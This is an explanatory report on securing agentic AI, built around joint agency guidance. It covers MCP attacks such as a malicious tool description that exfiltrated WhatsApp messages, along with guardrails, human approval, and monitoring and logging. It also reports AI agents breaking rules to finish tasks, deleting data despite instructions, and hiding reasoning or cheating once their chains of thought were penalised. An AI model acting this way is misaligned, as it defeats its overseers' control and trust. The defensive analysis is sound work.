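A better check uses something other than a model's opinion. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 agents that construct portfolios, warns that a shared model could turn their apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models and adding conventional calculations whose results don't depend on any model. Ordinary software can compare a payment amount with the purchase order or run a program's tests. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), agents received false tool results while solving mathematical problems. Their accuracy fell most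 when they checked nothing, and a mandatory review greatly reduced the loss. One tested method checked the answer with a different operation, such as substituting a solution back into its equation. A company can't check every action this way, but it could reserve votes among agents for judgements that no record or calculation can settle.

### Restricting components and containing failures

The agencies want operators to allow only approved versions of approved tools, and to check regularly that they are still secure. A separate registry would list all third-party components. These measures would stop the agent in the main scenario from picking an unknown tool. They would also prevent squatting if operators list each tool by publisher and version, not just by name. They wouldn't stop an attacker who takes over an approved tool's publisher and issues a malicious update, unless someone examines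 the update before approving it.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components inside a piece of software. The agencies refer buyers to two CISA documents on SBOMs. An SBOM is most useful after researchers discover a flaw in a widely used component, because a company can search its SBOMs to find which agents use that component. The list doesn't show whether a component is malicious, and it soon becomes incomplete if the agent loads new packages while running.

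Separating the Reader from the Actuator, which would limit the procurement fraud, would also help here, with an Orchestrator to assign the work. A Reader misled by the malicious tool couldn't change anything itself, though its messages could still mislead the Actuator.

Segmentation limits how far a failure can spread. A company might put the agents that handle public web pages in one part of the network and those that handle customer records in another, with only a few controlled connections between them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* supports this, since how quickly a compromise spreads depends on the agents' shared memory and the routes between them. Segmentation achieves little if both groups write to the same memory.

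For the same reason, the agencies want agents to run in enclaves, isolated areas from which an agent cannot write to the logs. Other software then has to record what the agents do. A compromised agent could still send false reports to that software, but it couldn't erase the record of its earlier actions.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard whose servers often lack authentication. Without a shared standard, a developer might have to write a separate connection for every combination of application and tool, so ten applications and twenty tools could require 200. With MCP, each application and each tool needs only one connection, or 30 in total. Products that have adopted MCP include ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security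 gaps in AI agent protocol*.

An MCP server offers one or more tools. The application contains an MCP client, which obtains each tool's name, description and input format and passes them to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the request to the server, which runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives the example of an assistant planning a trip abroad, which can find the nearest international airport, look up visa rules and recommend flights from one short request. The user sees a single itinerary, but text from several outside services may have passed through the same model.

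The joint guidance doesn't mention MCP. NSA (2026) released its information sheet on MCP on 20 May, three weeks after the guidance, and wrote it alone, so it doesn't carry the other five agencies' authority. The sheet makes several of the guidance's general warnings more specific. For example, some MCP software automatically looks up tool names in public registries or local modules, and many clients can't specify exactly which tool they mean. An attacker can exploit this with a tool of the same name.

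In the most instructive case, researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The servers were not directly connected, but the malicious tool's description led the client to expose the user's messages. The malicious server had presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use, so a careful review at installation would have found nothing wrong.

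The general weakness behind this, which NSA identifies, is that a server can often change what it does without new approval. The joint guidance's list of approved versions works well for software that a company installs itself, but an outside server can change its code without changing its version number. The client could store each approved description and reject any change to it. This would have caught the WhatsApp attack but would miss a code change that left the description the same. NSA's preference for running servers locally, especially for private data, addresses more of the problem.

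The sheet makes nine recommendations. Several are more practical than anything in the joint guidance:

- Choose MCP projects that someone still maintains, since many popular servers have been abandoned.
- Send outgoing traffic through a filter that allows only specified addresses.
- Run each tool in a sandbox, using the isolation features of the operating system.
- Scan the company's network for MCP servers that lack a login or that nobody authorised.

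NSA also advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next stage. In the orchestration scenario, downstream agents trusted the output they received. Software can easily reject output that is too long or in the wrong format, but it can't easily detect fabricated content in a valid format. NSA suggests scanning for forbidden keywords as well, although attackers can evade such scans by rewording. It warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature.

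MCP does not enforce encryption or check whether anyone has altered a message. NSA proposes adding digital signatures and expiry times, which would prevent the replayed payment described earlier. A company can add these between clients and servers it controls, but an outside supplier's server would also have to support them, and MCP doesn't require that.

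## Guardrails and human approval

An approved tool can still send an agent a harmful request, so a company also needs limits on the agent's actions. A guardrail is a rule or filter that blocks or limits those actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several kinds, along with human approval for actions that could do serious damage or would be hard to undo.

### Written rules and enforced limits

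The agencies advise operators to give an agent clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. For example, a company might add "Never delete logs" to the model's standing instructions. Adding such a rule takes almost no effort and may be enough when a request is merely ambiguous. But the rule is only more text in the prompt, and the agencies warn that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions" to achieve their objectives.

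*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Agents are especially likely to break a rule that prevents them from finishing a job. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes tests of agents on tasks that were impossible under the stated rules, using a harness that kept the agents working. They broke the rules in 65.3 per cent of cases when the user left decisions to them, and in 41.7 per cent when the user asked for the basis of each action.

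Obedience also varies between models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models on choosing suppliers under an environmental regulation written into their instructions. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, the models' compliance rates differed by as much as 46 percentage points, and benchmark scores didn't predict which models would comply.

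An enforced limit is one that software outside the model applies. A deny list makes the harness refuse certain commands, while an API-level policy makes the service that receives a request refuse it. If a deny list bans only the usual command for deleting files, the agent could still delete them with a short Python script, because the harness would treat it as an ordinary request to run Python. If the log server rejects every deletion from the agent's account, the deletion fails however the agent writes the command.

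The agencies also recommend "declarative safety contracts" that agents cannot override. They don't define the term, but it presumably means conditions that software checks each action against, such as keeping at least 95 per cent of servers online. This works only if the agent has no permission to edit the conditions or switch off the software.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for such checks. Deny rules come first and override everything else, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. A tired reviewer therefore can't approve something the company has banned. The agencies list written rules alongside enforced limits without explaining that a model can ignore written rules. A company should rely on enforced limits to prevent any outcome it could not tolerate.

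### A second agent as a checker

Fixed rules work poorly when the harm depends on context. For example, uploading a report to the company's private storage is routine, but uploading it to a public website is a leak. The agencies suggest that a secondary agent check new tasks against policy in such cases before they are carried out. OpenAI and Anthropic have built similar checkers into their coding agents, but these assess individual actions rather than whole tasks.

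*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex can act freely inside a sandbox while a separate agent reviews its requests to do anything outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex then found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

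The main agent's output might persuade the checker to approve a bad action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company tries to prevent this in Claude Code, its coding agent. The checking model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools returned, so excuses and planted instructions don't reach it directly. But without that text, the classifier can't always determine where a detail, such as a job number, came from.

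That classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. OpenAI's reviewing agent caught 90.3 per cent of artificial cases of this kind, but testers also found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. A second agent can therefore supplement hard limits but not replace them.

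### When an agent should stop

The agencies want systems to be fail-safe by default, so that an agent stops and refers uncertain situations to a human reviewer. But an agent can be wrong without recognising any uncertainty. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment, and an instruction to stop when unsure might not have helped. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests Claude has some ability to recognise when it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

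Software can also stop an agent, without relying on the model's judgement, when a check fails, a permission has expired or nobody answers a request for approval. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the program ends instead. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, suggests a time limit on requests in case the main reviewer is unavailable. After that, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, which should be refusal for a dangerous action.

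Stopping can cause damage too, since an agent that stops halfway through installing an update may leave the machine unusable. The agencies therefore also recommend graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some functions when others fail. An update agent that loses contact with its reviewer could finish updating the current machine, start no others and continue to report which machines need patches.

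### Human control before, during and after an action

The agencies want people to be able to approve decisions in advance, watch and interrupt the agent while it works, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards. Only prior approval can stop an action that is instant and permanent. To interrupt an agent, someone needs enough time to notice the problem, and the PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds. To reverse an action, they need a backup or some other way to restore what was there.

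The most important rule is that system designers or operators, not the agentic system, must decide when an action needs approval. An agent assigned to finish a job has a reason to avoid interruptions, and its model might label a deletion as routine maintenance. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar argument for a separate reviewer, because pressure to complete a task can make an approval requirement look like another obstacle.

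A strict reading of this rule would forbid the mode described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". The classifier that makes these decisions is separate from the main agent, but the agencies' definition of an agentic system covers all its agents. However, the agencies also recommend using agents to check other agents, and multi-agent approval for moderate-stakes actions. The advice is consistent if designers set a fixed list of actions that always go to a person and let a second agent handle only the rest.

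People should also check that list themselves. Yan used a Claude model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and simulated a ban on each type of action. In a test that deliberately included ambiguous tools, the bans missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked.

Finally, the approval has to cover the action the system carries out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action carried out differs from the one approved. One precaution is to tie the approval to the exact command and target, so that any change requires a new approval.

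### The patching scenario

In the agencies' scenario for behaviour risks, a company uses an agent to install security patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to patch every machine and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patches and deletes the logs. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion no matter who asks.

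Firewall logs record the connections a network has allowed or blocked, so deleting them could hide a break-in. The wording of the request obscures the deletion by attaching it to a useful job and using a vague verb. A "do-not-do" rule might lead the model to archive the logs instead, but only an enforced limit would protect them whatever the model did.

Anthropic describes a similar real case in which a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository). The agent found matching branches on the remote server and deleted them, although the user may have meant only local copies. Anthropic designed its classifier to block such a deletion because the request was vague and the result irreversible.

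The insider could get around this by asking for the deletion in plain words. Checkers of this kind give weight to what the user wants. OpenAI's *running codex safely* explains that the company's reviewing agent can approve even high-risk actions with enough authorisation from the user. In the patching scenario, the insider clearly wants the deletion but has no right to order it. The checker would need to know that, or the insider's company would need a rule that applies to everyone. Anthropic's default rules, for example, block attempts to disable logging.

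The agencies propose quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. Patching can go ahead in the meantime if someone with authority has approved it. The agencies don't specify who should review the deletion. Coding agents usually show the approval prompt to the person who assigned the task, but here that person is the insider. The request has to go to someone else, preferably a member of the IT group who can see who made it.

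### Deciding which actions need approval

The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they give no scale or worked example. The update agent's actions might be classified like this:

| Action | Impact if it goes wrong | Likelihood of harm | Reversibility | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inventory of machines | Low, unless the list leaks | Low | Nothing to undo, but a leak would be permanent | Run automatically with read-only access, and block outside recipients |
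| Patch one test machine | Low | Moderate, since a patch may break other software | High, if the agent first saves a copy of the system | Run automatically, then test the machine |
| Patch every machine | High, since a bad patch could stop the company's work | Low to moderate after a successful test | Partial, since some machines may need repair by hand | A person approves the plan; software installs it in batches and stops if machines fail |
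| Delete firewall logs | High, since evidence of an attack could disappear | High when the request is unexpected or comes from outside the IT group | None without a separate copy | Block the agent's account from deleting logs; quarantine the request for an authorised person to review |

The guidance sets different safeguards for the same operation depending on its scale. Installing a patch on every machine needs approval, even though each installation is the same as the one on the test machine. A rule based only on the command would not distinguish the two cases.

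Actions, like permissions, can be more dangerous in combination. If the agent reads the inventory and then emails it to a stranger, it could tell an attacker which machines lack patches. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out, an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

Reasonable people may classify actions differently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) asked an LLM to label 125 coding actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers may agree more or less, but a company that lets whoever is on duty classify actions can expect inconsistent decisions.

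### What approval costs

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one that the system flags. If the system flags 5 per cent, the person reviews 20 actions in an hour. If it flags 50 per cent, reviewing all 200 takes ten hours, which is more than one person's working day, and the agent may be idle while it waits. A reviewer with only an hour for all 200 would have 18 seconds for each.

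Flagging more actions can even reduce safety, because a tired reviewer may stop fewer of the dangerous ones. Suppose four of the 400 actions are dangerous. A selective system flags 20 actions, including three of the dangerous ones, and an attentive reviewer stops 80 per cent of those three, or 2.4 on average. A broad system flags 200 actions, including all four dangerous ones, but a tired reviewer stops only 20 per cent of the four, or 0.8 on average. These percentages are invented for illustration.

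Turan found the same pattern in a simulation where reviewers were perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of requests and then became less reliable. With a capacity of 50 requests, sending 72 per cent of the actions to the reviewer let through 22 per cent of the dangerous ones, while sending every action let through 39 per cent. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, so it isn't evidence of how quickly real people tire.

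An attacker could exploit this fatigue by sending harmless requests first. In another of Turan's simulations, an attack that followed 50 harmless actions succeeded 40 per cent of the time when the system flagged 88 per cent of routine actions, but never when it flagged 26 per cent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

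### How well people review

The guidance doesn't mention approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent products make both problems worse because users have to judge large amounts of fast-moving technical material while doing their own work.

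In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most requests are probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of how carefully people check prompts. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

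Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so asking people about every command would have added very little protection. Although Anthropic has a commercial interest in automatic approval, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, the difference is very large.

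People did better in Yan's experiment. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unwanted ones. The session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Some of the unwanted actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, were also easier to recognise than a dangerous command.

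Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only 39.6 per cent of the unwanted actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so a user's confidence is weak evidence of how well the safeguard works.

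Checking finished work has similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but when faulty code passed the visible checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident.

Many users avoid reviewing actions at all. According to Anthropic's February figures, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. At OpenAI, a "sizable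 minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't explain an action's effects contributed to 31. Permissions also tend to accumulate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 production systems and found that only two let users or administrators narrow what they had already allowed.

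*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures are probably worse.

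### Better checkpoints, reversibility and interruption

This evidence is a strong argument against asking people to approve everything, but a weaker one against requiring approval for a few serious actions. The agencies mostly recommend approval for serious actions, and give system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples that may need a checkpoint. But elsewhere they call for "mandatory human approval for decision-making steps". An agent makes a decision at almost every step, so a company that took this literally would soon have the ten-hour queue. Outgoing traffic is also too broad a category for many agents, which may contact outside services hundreds of times a day.

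People may review plans better than single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently not approving them by reflex. However, an agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues note that developers tend to trust plans as accurate guides to what the agent will do. Software should therefore request approval again if an action departs from the approved plan.

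The prompt should also explain what an action would do. For the insider's request, a reviewer needs to know which logs would be deleted, who asked for the deletion and whether a copy exists, none of which the deletion command shows on its own.

Making actions reversible reduces the need for approval. The update agent could move logs to protected storage for 30 days instead of deleting them, and save a copy of each machine before patching it. In their conclusion, the agencies rank reversibility above efficiency gains. Backups cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a customer list. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 400 actions a day would need about three approvals, which would take a reviewer ten minutes. But the estimate relied on Claude's judgement, and nearly half the calls were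 for software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo.

Anthropic also argues for interruption as an alternative to prior approval. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, even though they approved more actions automatically. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and opposes rules that would require approval of every action. The safety benefit is less certain, because stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the main reasons listed for interrupting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

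Anyone who interrupts or approves an agent's actions must also understand the work well enough to recognise a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", that operators get less practice at stepping in as a system does more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. A company could measure whether this helps by occasionally showing its reviewers fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many they reject.

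## Monitoring, logs and responsibility

Some mistakes will get past both access limits and human approval, and someone then has to work out what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list as an accountability risk that an agentic system can obscure what caused an action. In ordinary software, an investigator can often trace a wrong result to a faulty line of code and reproduce it by running the program again. This is harder with agents because the cause may lie in how several models, tools and messages combined, and the next run may turn out differently.

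### A payment error with no obvious culprit

In the agencies' scenario, a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent work together on a task such as approving a payment or updating a record. Each makes part of the decision within a limited role, and the outcome is wrong. The logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is opaque, so the organisation struggles to explain the error, assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance.

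The agencies don't describe the error itself. Suppose an American supplier sends a British company an invoice for $9,000. The retrieval agent passes on "9,000" without the dollar sign, because the agents' message format has no currency field. The planning agent tells the execution agent to pay the supplier 9,000, and the payment tool fills in pounds, its default. At $1.25 to the pound, the company owed £7,200, so it has overpaid by £1,800.

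Each agent's log looks correct. The retrieval agent copied the number accurately, the planning agent passed it on, and the execution agent paid the amount in its instructions. The main fault is in the message format, which an engineer may have designed months earlier. An investigator who saw only the last log would probably blame the payment tool.

### Why the trail is hard to follow

Agents can start secondary tasks and create sub-agents that their operators don't always see. If the retrieval agent had asked a sub-agent to read the invoice, the sub-agent's log entries would need to include the original job's number. Otherwise the investigator couldn't tell which of the day's file reads led to the payment.

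Rerunning a job may not reproduce what the agent did. The agencies point out that identical prompts can produce different actions, because models choose their output partly at random and the surrounding text or outside data may have changed. If an investigator had rerun Anthropic's research model once from the point where it broke off its attack, the model would probably have continued the attack.

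Complete records are also large and repetitive, since the model processes the whole text again at every step. Suppose an agent calls its model 50 times, starting with 5,000 tokens and adding 2,000 before each later call. A log of the full text of every call would hold 2.7 million tokens, while a log of only the new text would hold 103,000. Software can rebuild the full text of each call from the shorter log, provided the log also records anything the harness removed or summarised.

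The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging that keeps "critical information", but they don't specify what is critical, which can be hard to know in advance. A company that extracted the amount from an invoice and then discarded the original to save space would have lost the dollar sign.

When an agent uses an outside tool, such as a conversion service, the company's log may show what the agent sent and what came back, but not whether the service also passed the invoice to someone else. The agencies warn that a compromised agent could use tools to smuggle data out, and that a faulty tool could leak it by accident. A network log can show where the company's own machines sent data, but only the service's operator can record what happened next. The company therefore needs a right to see the operator's records.

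An agent that acts every two seconds produces 1,800 log entries an hour, far more than one person could follow even if the log were perfect. The agencies therefore recommend software that raises alerts or pauses the agent, alongside human review.

### What a usable log entry contains

The agencies ask developers to turn on logging by default and to keep unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents. They also want readable records of which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and what each tool returned. A unified log would place the invoice for "$9,000" beside the message that contained only "9,000", which would make the missing currency easy to spot.

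The agencies don't provide a template. An entry for the mistaken payment might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | The order of events across different systems |
| Job and step | Job 7731, step 14, started by step 13 | Where the action belongs in the chain |
| Agent and version | Execution agent 2, with the versions of its model and instructions | Which agent acted, and whether someone had recently changed it |
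| Authority | Request from an accounts clerk, delegated by the planning agent | Whose permission the agent was using |
| Approved goal | "Pay approved invoices by their due date", version 6 | Whether the action fits the job |
| Input | "Pay 9,000 to supplier 318" | What the agent received |
| Source | Invoice 2291, with a link to a protected copy | What the supplier actually charged |
| Tool call | Payment tool, 9,000, currency not supplied, default GBP | That the tool chose the currency |
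| Permission check | Allowed by rule 41; no human approval needed below £10,000 | Why nothing stopped the payment |
| Result | The bank's confirmation of £9,000 | What happened, independently of the agent's report |
| Integrity check | A digital fingerprint linked to the previous entry | Whether anyone has altered or removed entries |

The entry for the tool call is the most useful here, because a log that recorded only the final £9,000 payment would omit the fact that no agent had specified pounds.

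The agencies warn that agentic systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company data and secret keys in one place. A detailed log adds to this risk by making a second copy, so developers should keep keys out of the log and restrict access to the stored text.

### Spotting trouble while the agent runs

The agencies recommend anomaly detection, in which software flags departures from an agent's behavioural baseline. The baseline describes what the agent normally does, such as the tools it uses and the size of its payments. This method is difficult to use when problems are rare. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, five of them harmful. A detector that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce about 104 alerts, of which 100 are false. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 25 out of 26 alerts may soon stop reading them carefully.

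The mistaken payment might not trigger an alert, because £9,000 to a regular supplier looks normal. A fixed rule that compares the currency of each payment with the currency on the invoice would catch it. Baselines are better for problems that nobody has written a rule for, such as an agent that starts reading personnel files. They also need updating when the company changes the model or the agent's job, and a baseline built while an agent was misbehaving would treat the misbehaviour as normal.

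Because an agent's goals can shift during a long job, the agencies recommend comparing its active objectives with an approved version before it acts. If the planning agent has turned "pay approved invoices by their due date" into "clear all open invoices today", the comparison should show that the word "approved" is missing. The many smaller goals that agents generate as they work are harder to check because they will never match the approved text exactly. The comparison also wouldn't detect the agent that skips security updates to maximise uptime, because the problem is how it pursues its goal, which hasn't changed.

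The agencies also want several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and software to flag differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did. The monitors' independence depends on where each gets its information. If the execution agent wrongly reports that it has paid invoice 2291 in full, two monitors that rely on this report will both miss the error, but a monitor that compares the bank's record with the original invoice will find it. An LLM monitor is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

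Monitoring and accountability depend on logs that can't be erased at will, and the agencies say a person must approve any request to delete them. Read literally, this rule would cover the routine deletion of old logs, which could mean thousands of approvals. A more practical reading is that a person approves a retention schedule, software follows it, and any incident suspends it.

### Reading the model's reasoning

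Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. The agencies advise operators to monitor this reasoning along with prompts, tool calls and memory, "not just the inputs and outputs". They also advise developers to use interpretability tools, which examine the numerical activity inside a model, to reveal the reasoning behind decisions. But in the next group of recommendations, they describe outputs as "some of the few concrete data points available for monitoring behaviour". This more cautious view fits the evidence better, because written reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision.

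Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in an average of 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint were generally longer than those that mentioned it.

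Those models are old, but Anthropic's 2026 study of its security incidents raises similar doubts about newer ones. What Mythos 5 wrote about possible harm did not reliably predict its actions. It was also less candid when it expected outsiders to see its answers, so it may be less candid with auditors.

A model's reasoning can still be worth monitoring. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the team heavily penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without revealing that intention in its reasoning. A company that relies on such monitoring should ask the developer whether it trained the model with such penalties.

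An admission in a model's reasoning gives an auditor a useful lead, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an improper note in a supplier's file influenced a payment. If models mention such notes in 25 per cent of the cases where the notes influence them, and never mention notes that had no effect, finding no mention should lower the auditor's estimate only to about 43 per cent.

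Experiments are a better way to test a suspected cause. For the overpayment, investigators could run the job 100 times in a sandbox with the original message format and 100 times with a currency field added. If the error is much rarer with the field, that is good evidence about the cause, regardless of how the agents explained their actions. The log entry should still link to the reasoning text, labelled as the model's own account.

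The advice on interpretability is harder to follow. Interpretability tools usually need access to a model's internal values, which companies that use a model over the internet rarely have. Some developers also give customers only a summary of the model's written reasoning. Even with full access, a researcher may identify one influence on a decision without being able to explain the whole decision. The agencies' claim that the tools can "ensure" observability is therefore too strong.

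### Who answers for the mistake

The agencies want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign clear responsibility for errors that the system causes. A risk owner decides whether the organisation should accept a particular risk. In the payment example, the head of finance might own the risk of wrong payments, while an engineering manager answers for the message format and the security team answers for the logs. The head of finance also needs the power to stop the agents, because otherwise the company would be holding someone responsible for losses that person could not prevent.

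The policy should name people or roles, not just departments, and cover nights and holidays if the agents run then. It should also identify who must reassess the risk after a change to a model or tool. Otherwise, the owner may be responsible for a system quite different from the one they approved.

Incident response needs the same preparation. The agencies recommend procedures to detect, contain and recover from the compromise of an agent, and regular tests of the plans and teams. Nobody compromised the agents that overpaid the supplier, so a plan written only for attacks might never come into use. A plan that covers errors as well could have the following steps:

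1. Pause new payments and withdraw the execution agent's credentials.
2. Copy the logs, memory and current context before restarting anything, since a restart may erase them.
3. Search for other foreign invoices that went through the same message format.
4. Contact the bank and the supplier to recover the money.
5. Correct the format, test it and restore payments in stages.

A company can rehearse this by planting a wrong payment in a test system and timing how long the team takes to find the cause. The rehearsal will also show whether anyone can stop the agents without halting unrelated work.

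For the investigation, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method that examines how the whole system allowed an incident instead of looking for one broken part. Investigators using it on the overpayment would ask why the message format lacked a currency, why the tool supplied a default and why no later check compared the payment with the invoice. Retraining the execution agent alone would fix none of these weaknesses.

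### What the guidance leaves open on liability

An internal policy can assign work within a company, but it can't decide who must legally bear a loss or bind an outside supplier. The agencies make separate recommendations to developers, vendors and operators but don't divide liability among them. If a developer designed the message format, a vendor sold the system with pounds as the default, and the operator required no approval for payments under £10,000, each could plausibly blame the others for a loss, much as PocketOS and its hosting company did.

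The guidance also doesn't settle whether an organisation that follows it has a legal defence, or who must hand over logs after an incident. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that using the threat frameworks the agencies cite may help create a "defensible record" that an organisation considered the risks. Such a record is evidence of care, but a court may still find the care insufficient. Companies therefore need to settle the main questions in their contracts, including who keeps which logs, how quickly each party must report a problem and who pays for different kinds of error.

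### The US contract clause on incident records

The guidance sets no period for keeping logs. A contract clause proposed by the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, would set a minimum period after security incidents. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring quotes the proposal's requirement to preserve logs, forensic images and other evidence "for a minimum of 90 calendar days from a security incident" involving government data.

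GSA issued a revised draft on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The draft's terms include the 90-day minimum, notice to the contracting officer within 72 hours, and daily updates until the contractor has resolved the incident (PolicyRisk, *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*).

GSA has since adopted the proposed clause, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It did so through a class deviation, a departure from its normal purchasing rules that officials can use before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will's account of the final version doesn't mention the 90-day requirement, so contractors would need to check the adopted text to see whether GSA kept it.

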